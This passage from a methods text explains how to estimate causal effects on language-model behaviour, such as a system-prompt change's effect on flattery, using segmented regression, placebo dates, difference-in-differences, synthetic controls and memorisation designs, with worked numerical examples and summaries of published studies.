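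A test with fixed user messages misses any effect that works through the user. Suppose a flattery feature raises the score at turn nine by 0.05 when the messages are fixed, and by 0.12 when users can respond to the warmer replies. The smaller figure is the feature's effect on the model's replies to a given set of messages, while the larger is the effect that people using the product would experience. Simulated users can respond in every copy of the conversation, so the larger effect can be measured too, but only for users who behave like the simulation.

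The first reply after the branch point is easier to study because it doesn't depend on any later message. Software can generate a treated and an untreated reply to the same live conversation, score both and show the user only one. It can also generate and score both replies for stored conversations. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying stored prefixes through a candidate model before an update. To estimate the update's effect, a provider should also run the current model on the same prefixes, with several rollouts from each.

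To measure effects over many turns with real people, researchers can randomise conversations instead of branching them. When a conversation reaches turn six, the software randomly either switches the feature on for the rest of it or leaves it off. Each prefix then continues in only one arm, so the experiment estimates the average effect across conversations, not the effect in a particular one. If the overall rates were 60% and 68%, the experiment would need about 560 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same number as for rollouts from a single prefix.

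People who return for several conversations should stay in the same arm, because habits they form with a flattering model may affect how they write to an ordinary one. Some users will also leave early, perhaps because of the intervention. If irritated users abandon the flattering version, the remaining conversations will make it look more popular than it is. The researcher should decide in advance how to score abandoned conversations and include every conversation that reached turn six in the analysis.

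## Projecting the old trend when no untreated copy exists

Branching requires a copy of the system from just before the intervention, which someone who can only send questions to a commercial chatbot doesn't have. When the provider changes the model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the old version may no longer be available outside the company. But an outsider who has asked the chatbot the same questions every week can still see from the earlier answers how its behaviour was changing. An interrupted time series extends that trend past the date of the change and compares it with the chatbot's later behaviour.

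A fixed model that answers the same questions in fresh conversations should produce a flat series with some noise. But a deployed product can drift because the model is only one part of it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policies among the other parts that can change. A provider may also move users to a new version gradually, so that the average answer shifts for weeks.

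### Segmented regression

Suppose weekly probes show the share of flattering replies rising steadily from 20% to 34% over eight weeks. The provider then changes the system prompt, and over the next eight weeks the share rises from 30% to 44%. The average was 27% before the change and 37% after it, so by a before-and-after comparison the new prompt raised flattery by 10 points. But the share was already rising by 2 points a week before the change. At that rate it would have been 36% in week nine and 50% in week 16. The observed figures are 6 points lower, so by this projection the new prompt reduced flattery.

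Segmented regression fits both stretches at once with the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃(t − T)D + e.

Its terms are as follows, with their values in the example:

- Y is the share of flattering replies in week t, and T is the first week after the change (9).
- D is 0 before week T and 1 from then on.
- b₀ is the level of the old trend at week 0 (18).
- b₁ is the weekly slope before the change (2).
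- b₂ is the gap between the new level and the projected one in week T (−6).
- b₃ is the change in slope (0).
- e is whatever the lines leave unexplained (0 here, though never in real data).

The estimated effect in week t is b₂ + b₃(t − T). If the share had instead stayed at 36% for all eight weeks after the change, b₂ would be 0 and b₃ would be −2, so the estimated effect would go from 0 in week nine to −14 points in week 16. Some analysts enter tD in place of (t − T)D. The fitted lines are the same, but b₂ then measures the gap at week 0, which in this second example would be a meaningless "jump" of 18 points.

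The projection is much less certain than the simple averages. If each weekly figure has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1 point. The gap between the two fitted lines has a standard error of 2 points in week nine and 3.8 points in week 16, because an error in the old slope grows with every week of projection. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −10 to −2 points in week nine and from about −14 to +2 points in week 16.

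Even these intervals are too narrow if neighbouring observations resemble each other. For example, a temporary change in a retrieval system might push the flattery score up for three weeks, and those three scores would carry little more information than one. If the correlation between successive errors is ρ, the true standard error of an average over a long series is about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the usual figure, or 1.7 times for ρ = 0.5. Newey–West standard errors allow for such correlation up to a lag the analyst chooses. They need a long series to work well, and 16 weeks is too short to estimate the correlation reliably.

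*The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a programme meant to improve care in 11 English ambulance services. The original analysis had fitted a single trend across the periods before and after the programme began, so it counted any steady improvement as a benefit. On that trend, the odds that stroke patients received the full set of recommended care rose by 6% a month. Taljaard and colleagues found that the odds were rising by 5% a month before the programme began. The programme added an estimated 2% a month, with an interval from −3% to 7%.

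Over the 86 weeks after the programme began, the odds of full stroke care rose fourfold, while the old trend alone would have produced a 2.9-fold rise. The 2.9-fold figure is very uncertain because it extends six months of data over another 20 months. The interval for the earlier growth ran from 0% to 10% a month, which compounds over 86 weeks to anything from no improvement to a more than sixfold one. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence that the programme worked, but it doesn't show that the programme failed.

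### What repeated probes of deployed models find

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected an unusually dense record of this kind. They asked 12 models more than 12,000 fixed questions about the election almost every day from July to November 2024. To compare free-text answers, they converted each one into a vector and measured its cosine distance from the same model's average answer to that question over the whole period.

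Their main plots show six models with no internet access, so news about the election could not have changed the answers. The answers still shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with the provider's switch from a May version to an August version under the same name. This shift is easy to analyze as an interrupted time series because the date of the update is known, the earlier record is long, and only the updated model changed.

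Several Claude and GPT models shared the September 3 step, and known model updates do not explain it. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so a change in the software that sent the questions seems at least as plausible. If one of those companies had announced a new system prompt that morning, an analyst using an interrupted time series for its model alone would have attributed the whole step to the prompt, because projecting the old trend cannot separate the effects of two events on the same date.

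In the study, Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate best fitted adjectives such as "trustworthy". They compared the answers up to 5 August, the date of Kamala Harris's nomination, with those from then until 12 November. They note that this is not a formal causal analysis of the nomination. All three steps fall in the later period, so the comparison could also reflect their effects.

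The distance measure can hide a change. Suppose a model's answers switch from one wording to another exactly halfway through the study. The average of all the answers lies midway between the two wordings, so both halves are equally far from it and the plotted line stays flat. Measuring distance from the average of the first few weeks would avoid this.

Answers also varied from day to day even though the researchers had set the models' temperature to 0, which should remove most of the randomness. Two readings are therefore a poor basis for a claim about a trend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two dates are not enough to tell whether the balance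 changed in one step, drifted steadily or fluctuates from week to week. The paper also reports that earlier researchers found two versions of GPT gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

A change in the measuring procedure can look like a change in the model. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia articles and counted refusals. In the first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, citing the text's length as a reason in 103 cases. From 15 August 2025, the researchers shortened the text after such a refusal and tried again. If every retry had succeeded, refusals would have fallen from 166 to 63 with no change in the model. Some retries failed, so the real drop would have been smaller.

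That month Dai and colleagues also saw GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content increase substantially. The new procedure could only reduce refusals, so it does not explain the increase. They also found that GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. This change is harder to assess because OpenAI had released the model on 7 August, so fortnightly monitoring could have produced at most two or three earlier readings from which to project a trend.

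### Dating the change

Providers do not always announce changes, and a researcher who picks the date at which the flattery scores jump most will find a jump whether or not anything happened. It is better to date the change from evidence other than those scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities reported for a single token. It flagged a change when a test statistic was high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This shows when something in the system changed, but not whether the change affected flattery.

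An alarm can also come late. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In the flattery example, suppose the researcher dates the new system prompt to week 11 instead of week 9. Two weeks of lowered scores then count as part of the old trend and flatten its slope from 2 points a week to 1.4. Over the remaining six weeks, the observed share averages only 0.1 points below the projection, so the two-week error hides almost the whole effect.

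Excluding weeks nine and ten from the analysis restores the correct −6. When an intervention takes time to take full effect, Taljaard and colleagues suggest either excluding the transition period or fitting a separate line to it. Either approach also suits a provider that moves users to a new model over several weeks.

### Whether the old trend would have continued

The projection assumes that the old trend would have continued unchanged. Observations after the change cannot test this directly, because they all include its effects, but knowing what caused the trend helps. If flattery was rising because the provider was moving users to a more flattering version, the rise would have ended once everyone had moved. If that happened in week eight, the untreated share would have stayed at 34%. The new prompt would then have lowered flattery by 4 points in week nine, but by week 16 flattery would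 be 10 points above the untreated share, and either the new prompt or some other cause would have to explain the later rise.

The choice of scale matters even if the trend does continue. A straight line fitted to a rising percentage eventually passes 100%, so analysts often fit the line to the log-odds instead. The two lines look almost the same over the eight early weeks. By week 16 the percentage line reaches 50% and the log-odds line reaches 54%, so the estimated effect is −6 percentage points using the first line and −10 using the second.

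The control arm of the simulated-student experiment by Leins and colleagues allows a direct test of projecting the old trend, because nobody intervened in those conversations, so the true effect is zero. The average symptom score fell by about 8 points between the first two measurements, from 27.5 to 19.5, and then by only about 2.39 points at each later measurement.

Suppose a researcher had two measurements, switched on an inert feature after the second, and extended the first decline as a straight line:

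| Measurement point | First decline extended | Control arm (fitted) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.6 | 17.2 | +5.6 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 14.8 | +11.1 |
| 5 | −4.3 | 12.4 | +16.7 |
| 6 | −12.2 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| 7 | −20.2 | 7.6 | +27.8 |

The projected scores are negative from the fifth point onwards, which is impossible because scores cannot fall below 0. By the end, the researcher would conclude that an intervention that never happened had kept the score 27.8 points higher. The most successful real intervention in the experiment had an effect of 12.2 points. Replacing the negative projections with 0 still leaves a false effect of 7.6 points.

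A logarithmic decline through the same two measurements does much better, predicting 5.2 at the seventh point, within 2.4 points of the true score. Leins and colleagues compared five shapes for the control arm and found that a single straight line fitted worst, while two lines that meet at the second point fitted best. But they could make that comparison because they had seven points from 200 untreated conversations. A straight line and a logarithmic curve fit two measurements equally well, so someone with only two has no basis for choosing between predictions of −20 and 5.

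### Placebo dates

With a longer record, the researcher can test the method on dates when no intervention took place. The researcher pretends that the intervention happened on one of these earlier dates, fits the same regression and checks for an estimated effect. If these placebo dates give effects as large as the real date does, the method is probably picking up bends and drifts that were already in the series.

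Two studies illustrate this method. Both test whether people's published writing changed after the release of AI systems, so they measure human writing (some of it perhaps produced with AI help) rather than model behaviour. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analysed the abstracts of 638,937 scientific preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. They fitted a segmented regression to monthly averages, with the break set at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and used Newey–West standard errors with lags of up to six months.

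In abstracts about AI, the slope for the word "across" increased after November 2022 by 6.1 standard deviations a year, measured against its earlier variation. Hubarava and Ineichen repeated the analysis with placebo dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the slope appeared to increase by 3.0, 3.7, 4.2 and 4.8. The placebo dates often gave changes in the same direction for other features too, which the researchers take as a sign of drift that began before ChatGPT. The real date still gave the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons they show. The exception was word length in statistics abstracts, where January 2021 gave a larger change.

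Part of this pattern could come from the months after November 2022, which Hubarava and Ineichen do not mention removing from the placebo fits. If those months stayed in, a real bend in 2022 would create apparent bends at earlier dates. For example, if a score stays flat for eight weeks and then rises by 2 points a week for eight more, a regression with a placebo date at week five gives a slope increase of 1.6 points a week, although nothing changed until week nine. Placebo fits should therefore stop at the real date of the intervention. Without that cut, the gradual increase from 3.0 to 6.1 could reflect early drift, a single late bend, or both.

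Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute the changes to AI use, since machine translation, editorial practice and fashion could also have contributed. They add a second analysis because a single change of slope describes temporary effects badly. Use of the word "delve", for example, rose sharply after 2022 and then declined, so its slope change is negative and not statistically significant. To catch such cases, they extend the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and average the gap between the observed and projected values.

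The placebo dates raised more doubt in Brogly and McElroy's *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025). They measured 175 grammatical and other linguistic features in 451 million headlines and links from news websites, published between 2016 and 2023. For comparison, they also fitted the regression to the release dates of earlier models. One was Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 and, as far as they know, never opened to the public.

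Headline writers could not have used Gopher, so a change after its announcement must have had another cause. The researchers excluded 91 features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot because they had also changed after one of the earlier dates. Only 13 features passed this check, and they are weak evidence because 175 tests at the 5% level produce about nine false positives on any one date. The paper's results also appear to mark seven of the 13 as having changed after either GPT-3 or Gopher. If so, only six passed both checks.

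Brogly and McElroy fitted ordinary regressions to daily averages. Limits on time and memory kept them from correcting for correlation between neighbouring days, which probably made their standard errors too small and produced extra "significant" changes at every date, real or placebo. The changes in the 91 rejected features could therefore come from old trends, standard errors that were too small, or both. Either way, this regression cannot support a claim about ChatGPT's effect on those features.

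Someone monitoring a chatbot needs a long record to use placebo dates well. With eight earlier weeks, a placebo date at week five leaves four observations on each side. At the noise level of the flattery example, the estimated jump has a standard error of 3 points, so the check would usually miss a false effect of 4 or 5 points. A year of weekly probes would allow dozens of placebo dates, enough to see how often the regression estimates a 6-point drop when there was no intervention. However, estimates from neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are not independent tests.

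### Switching the intervention off and on again

An outsider cannot reverse a provider's update, but a company that builds on the provider's model can switch its own instructions on and off repeatedly. An on-off-on design checks whether the behaviour reverses with each switch. A single outside event is less likely to coincide with several switches in alternating directions than with one.

An off-on-off design also cancels a straight-line trend if the three phases are equally long. Suppose flattery starts at 20% and rises by 2 points a week, and the company uses an instruction that lowers it by 6 points only in weeks five to eight. The averages for the three four-week phases are then 23%, 25% and 39%. Comparing only the first two makes the instruction appear to raise flattery by 2 points. But the two phases without the instruction average 31%, and the middle phase is 6 points lower, which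 is the correct effect. The same calculation works for an on-off-on sequence with the signs reversed.

This calculation gives the wrong answer when the trend is not a straight line. If the instruction has no effect, and flattery rises in the same way but levels off at 30% from week six, the three phases average 23%, 29.5% and 30%. The middle phase is 3 points above the average of the other two, so the instruction appears to increase flattery. Switching more often reduces the error, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short period. Switching in a random order also keeps the phases from lining up with a regular cycle, such as heavier use on weekdays.

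The design fails when the intervention's effect continues after the intervention ends, as happens when it carries over within a conversation. Weekly probes in fresh conversations avoid this unless the product remembers earlier chats. The design also fails for changes that nobody can simply switch off, such as further training. A company that kept the old weights could reload them, but it could then run both versions side by side and would not need to switch.

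### Starting at different times in different places

Staggered starts suit interventions that have to stay on. A company whose chatbot serves users in English, German and Japanese could add the instruction against flattery in week five for one language, week nine for the next and week 13 for the last. If flattery in each language drops below its projected level when that language gets the instruction, a single event such as an unannounced model update is unlikely to explain the drops. An update would probably affect all three languages at once, like the September step that several models shared in the data from Cen and colleagues.

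Staggering the start dates does not remove a trend. If flattery is rising in every language, a before-and-after comparison will show an increase at all three starts even if the instruction has no effect, and the agreement between languages will make the false result look well replicated. Each language's series still needs its own projection. Taljaard and colleagues describe fitting a segmented regression at each site and then averaging the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

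The starts must also be far enough apart. If an instruction takes six weeks to have its full effect and is introduced in German before those six weeks have passed in English, the English replies will still be changing, and the researcher can no longer see three separate changes. The design also can't separate the languages if the intervention in one affects the others, for instance because the provider trains the shared model on conversations from all three. Flattery in Japanese might then fall before the instruction is introduced there, and the researcher would mistake the fall for part of the old trend when projecting it.

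Psychologists who use this design often wait until each series looks stable before they intervene. The start then depends on the measured behaviour, which makes this a triggered intervention, and the stable stretch may be partly luck. Choosing the dates at random in advance avoids this problem. If each language's start is equally likely to fall in any of ten weeks, and the instruction does nothing, the probability that each of the three series has its largest drop in its own starting week is 1 in 1,000. With two languages, it is 1 in 100. These odds assume that the company drew the dates independently and kept to them, and that the researcher looked only for a drop in the starting week. If the researcher would also have accepted a drop one or two weeks later, up to three weeks would count as a match in each language, and the probability with three languages could rise to 27 in 1,000.

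## Subtracting the change in an untreated comparison

On 3 September 2024 several Claude and GPT models shifted together. If one of them had received a new system prompt that day, another that kept its old prompt would have shown how much of the shift had nothing to do with the prompt. Difference-in-differences uses this kind of comparison to estimate how far the treated series would have moved anyway. With T for the treated series, C for the comparison, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the estimate is

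(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose flattery rises from 30% to 42% in a chatbot whose provider changed its prompt. Over the same weeks, it rises from 20% to 29% in a chatbot whose provider changed nothing. The estimated effect of the prompt change is 12 − 9 = 3 percentage points. The two chatbots can start at different levels because the estimate uses only the change in each.

Without the new prompt, however, both chatbots must have changed by the same amount. This is the parallel-trends assumption:

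E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | treated] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | comparison].

The subscripts mark the time, and (0) again means "without the intervention". Nobody can observe the left-hand side once the intervention has started. If flattery in the treated chatbot would have risen by 14 points anyway, the new prompt lowered it by 2 points. The estimate of +3 would then be wrong by 5 points, which is the difference between the two untreated changes. The assumption was fairly safe in the simulated-student experiment, where the same subtraction gave a 12.2-point benefit, because the researchers generated both arms in the same way.

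### How much a model remembers of one text

A model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the loss on some text falls from 3.0 to 2.5 after the model trains on it. The model also trained on many other texts in the same period and improved in general, so its loss on comparable texts that were not in its training data fell too, from 3.0 to 2.7. Subtracting the second change from the first gives (2.5 − 3.0) − (2.7 − 3.0) = −0.2, so training on the text accounts for an estimated 0.2 of the 0.5 fall.

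*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) introduced this use of the design. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict that text. Earlier researchers had estimated this effect by training many models with and without the text, which is expensive and describes an architecture rather than one model. Others had counted the passages a model could reproduce word for word, which treats Y(0) as zero. That is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but not for a short, predictable one that a model could complete without having seen it.

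Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. Lesci and colleagues grouped the sequences that a model had trained on between two checkpoints and sampled 100 from each group. They also took 2,000 sequences from the validation set, which the models never trained on. Every sequence was 2,049 tokens long, and they measured its log-likelihood at 96 checkpoints. To estimate how much a model had memorised a group at a later checkpoint, they took the group's change in log-likelihood since the last checkpoint before the model trained on it and subtracted the validation set's change over the same steps.

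Subtracting each set's starting level removes any constant difference in difficulty between the seen and unseen texts, and usually makes the estimate more precise. Comparing the two sets at checkpoint c alone would be simpler, but it requires them to be equally difficult, which they may not be if, for instance, the developers removed duplicates only from the training data.

The design also assumes that training on a text has no effect before that training happens. A near-copy earlier in the training data would break this assumption, because the model would already have learned part of the text by the baseline checkpoint and the estimate would be too small. Lesci and colleagues reduced the risk by using the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

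Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. This effect then faded on average, levelling off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. By the end of the first pass through the data, at step 95,000, many groups had left no detectable trace, and the most recent groups had left the strongest traces. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from a 410-million-parameter model could predict those of the 12-billion-parameter one.

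Lesci and colleagues infer that developers should place texts they do not want memorised early in training. A later experiment suggests that the benefit of early placement depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents at different points in a 50-billion-token stage during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Inserting documents in the first 4,000 updates raised their log-likelihood by up to 0.084 per token, and 21% of that gain remained at the end. Inserting them after update 20,000 raised it by 0.022, and 82% of that gain remained. Both groups therefore finished with a gain of about 0.018, so early placement did not reduce memorisation.

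### When the comparison texts learn too

Banaei and colleagues could also check how much the intervention had changed the comparison texts. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. The institute's run served as the untreated continuation. The researchers had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert.

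Their estimate compares two models instead of one model at two times. They take the difference in log-likelihood between the two models on the inserted document and subtract the same difference on its held-out partner. Over 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document in each pair inserted once, the effect was 0.0221 per token. But the held-out partners had also become more probable, by 0.0243, although neither model had trained on them. Comparing the two models on the inserted documents alone would have given an effect about twice as large.

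The shift in held-out texts was largest for scientific papers from arXiv, which made up 90% of the inserted tokens. Held-out papers gained 0.0421, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. If the comparison texts come from a different source, subtracting their change no longer removes this shared gain. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not have corrected this error.

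This is an example of interference, in which treating one unit changes the outcome of another. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* as a central threat to any study that draws its treated and untreated units from a single training run. All the texts share one set of weights, so training on one text changes how the model processes the rest. König and colleagues add that researchers have discussed this problem far less than systematic differences between the groups.

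Interference changes what the estimate means. In the opening example, the loss on unseen texts fell by 0.3. Suppose 0.05 of that fall came from training on the treated texts, which covered similar subjects. Without any of the treated texts in training, the loss on them would have fallen by only 0.25, so training on the whole set lowered it by a further 0.25, not 0.2. The smaller estimate is still the right one for testing whether the model learned a particular text beyond what it learned from others like it, but a developer deciding whether to remove the whole set should use the larger one.

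König and colleagues sort threats to validity into four kinds. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the sample. Internal validity, which interference and unequal trends threaten, concerns whether the estimate reflects a causal effect. External validity concerns whether the effect carries over to the models or units of interest, and construct validity concerns whether the researchers measured the right thing. Designs within one run are weak on external validity in one respect, because they estimate an average over many texts, which can reveal little about individual cases. In the data from Banaei and colleagues, the effect's standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than its mean. A detector based on the difference between the two models, with its threshold set to falsely flag 1% of unseen documents, found only 3.8% of those the model had trained on.

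### Subtraction without a "before"

Some interventions leave no earlier measurement to subtract. For example, developers fix a model's vocabulary before training starts, so they can't measure how the same model treated a word fragment before it had its own token. The software that builds a vocabulary adds fragments one at a time and stops at a size the developers choose. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci et al., 2025) instead compares fragments just inside that cutoff with fragments just outside it, assuming the two sets would behave alike if both had been left out. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect only for fragments near the cutoff.

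In other experiments, both differences are between conditions. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tests whether adding images to training harms grammatical accuracy less in models that reuse their layers in a loop than in standard ones. Training with images also required different text, so the change in accuracy within either architecture combines the effects of the images and the text. Subtracting the standard model's change from the looped model's change removes any effect of the new text that is the same in both. If looped models handle the new text better, that advantage remains in the result.

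The same reasoning can separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what happens in it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models go on following instructions that a user has replaced or withdrawn. The researchers turned coding, mathematics and other tasks into conversations in which, for example, the user asks for one programming language and later switches to another. As they allowed more revisions, the mean score fell from .476 to .384. But the average conversation also grew from 13.2 turns to 37.1, so length alone might explain the lower scores.

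Zhang and colleagues therefore built a turn-matched control. The user states the complete final task in the first turn, then spends the remaining turns confirming that nothing has changed. The number of turns is identical to that of the conversations with revisions, and the user's messages are of comparable length. On 125 tasks, the mean scores were:

| Condition | Mean score | Loss from the single turn |
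|---|---|---|
| Final task in a single turn | .778 | – |
| Same number of turns, no revisions | .734 | .044 |
| Revised task | .469 | .309 |

The extra turns account for .044 of the loss, about a seventh, and with so few tasks that much could be due to chance. The other .265 comes from something else about the revised conversations. Zhang and colleagues claim only that length alone does not explain the loss, because the control does not separate the effect of the revisions' wording from the effect of their kind or number.

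The control also gives the model the whole task at once, whereas the revised conversations supply parts of it over several turns. Some of the .265 could therefore come from having to assemble the task, which would be hard even if the user never changed their mind. A second control that revealed the final task piece by piece, without revisions, would measure that part.

### Testing for parallel trends

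Researchers usually check the parallel-trends assumption by comparing the two series before the intervention. Matching trends support the assumption, but they do not prove that the trends would have continued to match without the intervention, since one series may reach its ceiling before the other.

The check can also miss a difference that already exists. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a 2022 review of the econometrics literature, describes simulations by the economist Jonathan Roth, based on papers in three leading economics journals. In them, differences in trend that the usual tests would detect only half the time often biased the result by at least as much as the estimated effect. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period went undetected 37% of the time, even with a sample of 1,000.

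The estimate can be further off, on average, in experiments that pass the test than in experiments overall. Suppose a researcher scores treated and comparison conversations at two turns before an intervention and one turn after it. Without the intervention, the gap between the two sets would widen by 5.5 points a turn, and each measured gap has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test at the 5% level on the first two gaps would miss the widening half the time. Difference-in-differences would be wrong by an average of 5.5 points across all such experiments, and by 6.6 points across those that pass the test. Experiments pass mainly when noise makes the second gap too small, and because that gap is also the baseline, the later change then looks too large.

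*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) describes the same pattern more generally. Selecting the experiments that pass a pre-trend test introduces no bias if the trends are parallel, but if they aren't, the experiments that pass tend to give especially bad estimates. A researcher who discards comparisons until one passes therefore gets less protection than they would expect from the 5% threshold.

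An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference in trends is small. The researcher decides how large a difference would be tolerable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the gap in the example had widened by a measured 1 point between the first two turns, with a 90% interval from −3.7 to +5.7 points, an ordinary test would not detect a difference in trends, but the data could not rule out a divergence of 5 points a turn. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied equivalence tests to data from a well-known study of policing and car theft. The results cast doubt on the study's estimated effects, because differences in trend too small for the traditional tests to detect could have produced them.

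A researcher can report how wrong the parallel-trends assumption would have to be to overturn the result. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed limiting the possible divergence after the intervention to a multiple, M, of the largest divergence seen before it. Suppose the estimated effect after one turn is 8 points, and the largest change in the gap between the series from one turn to the next was 3 points before the intervention. Leaving sampling error aside, the effect lies between 5 and 11 points if M is 1, and between 2 and 14 if M is 2. The sign could reverse only if the divergence were more than about 2.7 times the largest seen before. The bounds widen with each later turn because the divergence can accumulate. If M is 1, an estimate of 8 points after three turns is compatible with an effect anywhere from −1 to 17.

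Banaei and colleagues had unusually good evidence for parallel trends. At the last checkpoint before the model reached an inserted document, the estimated effect was within 0.0011 of zero, about a twentieth of the final effect, for documents inserted in every part of the run. The coin flip was also a reason to expect parallel trends, independent of this test.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Two trends can be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose the rate of flattery rose from 10% to 20% in the treated chatbot and from 40% to 50% in the comparison. Both rose by 10 percentage points, so on that scale the intervention had no effect. In log-odds, the treated chatbot rose by 0.81 and the comparison by 0.41, so on that scale the intervention raised flattery. A rise of 0.41 would have taken the treated chatbot only to 14%.

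If the chatbots swap places, the estimate in points is still zero, but the log-odds estimate becomes negative. The comparison's log-odds rise of 0.81 would have taken the treated chatbot from 40% to 60%, so reaching only 50% looks like a reduction of 10 points. Collecting more data won't show which estimate is right. If steering and context both add to the log-odds, as in the model by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, log-odds are the natural scale for a feature experiment. A researcher should choose a scale before seeing the results and also report the estimate on the other scale.

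Starting both series at the same level avoids most of the problem. If both chatbots begin at 30% and the comparison rises to 40%, either scale predicts 40% for the treated chatbot. The texts in the opening example started at the same loss of 3.0 for this reason. Flat trends before the intervention do not help, because two flat series are parallel on every scale and may still respond differently to later events.

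### Comparing successive models

Calendar time is a confounder when researchers compare older models with newer ones. König and colleagues note that recent model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but over the same years developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks. Researchers who simply compare old and new models attribute the effects of both changes to architecture.

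Subtracting the progress of companies that kept the old architecture removes the improvement common to the whole industry. It doesn't remove the effect of other changes that one company made at the same time as its new architecture, such as revising its training set. Companies' publication practices can also differ. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. If a company began doing this between two releases, it would appear to progress faster than the others even if its models were no better.

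A company that builds on someone else's model can often find a closer comparison. Suppose it moves all its products from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0 and, in the same month, adds an instruction against flattery to one of them. A product that changes models without getting the instruction will show how much flattery falls because of the new model. The two products should have similar users and prompts, since the new model may affect a tutoring service and a shopping assistant differently.

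### Synthetic controls

Sometimes no single comparison follows the treated series well, but a mixture of several does. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated series, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average matches the treated series before the intervention, then uses the same average to estimate what would have happened afterwards. In this example, the provider of the treated chatbot changes its prompt after week three, and the figures are percentages of flattering replies:

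| Series | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated chatbot | 35 | 39 | 43 | 45 |
| Chatbot A | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Chatbot B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| One quarter A, three quarters B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 47 |

The mixture reaches 47% in week four, so the estimated effect of the new prompt is −2 points. Difference-in-differences from week three to week four would have given +1 point with chatbot A as the comparison and −3 with chatbot B. In the earlier weeks, neither A nor B followed a trend parallel to the treated chatbot's.

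In practice, three weeks is far too short a record. With many untreated chatbots and so little data, some mixture will match the treated series by fitting its noise, and the match will not last. A mixture also cannot reproduce a series that lies above or below all the others. Finally, the intervention must not affect the untreated chatbots, a condition that would fail if a rival provider copied the new prompt.

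To judge whether a gap of 2 points is unusual, the researcher can build a synthetic control for each untreated chatbot, as if its provider had changed the prompt in the same week. These are placebo tests across systems instead of dates. If several untreated chatbots show gaps as large as the treated one's, the result is weak evidence of an effect. With 19 untreated chatbots, the treated one would show the largest gap by chance 5% of the time, assuming all 20 were equally likely to receive the new prompt. The comparison is fair only if the synthetic controls fit about equally well before the intervention, since a poor fit then tends to leave a large gap afterward.

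## Interventions made during training

A developer that saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model made partway through training, can return to one from before the intervention and train again from there without it. The second run then serves as the comparison, in place of other companies' chatbots. This is useful because training is meant to change behaviour, so the model's behaviour would usually have changed even without the intervention.

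### Learning curves as pre-existing trends

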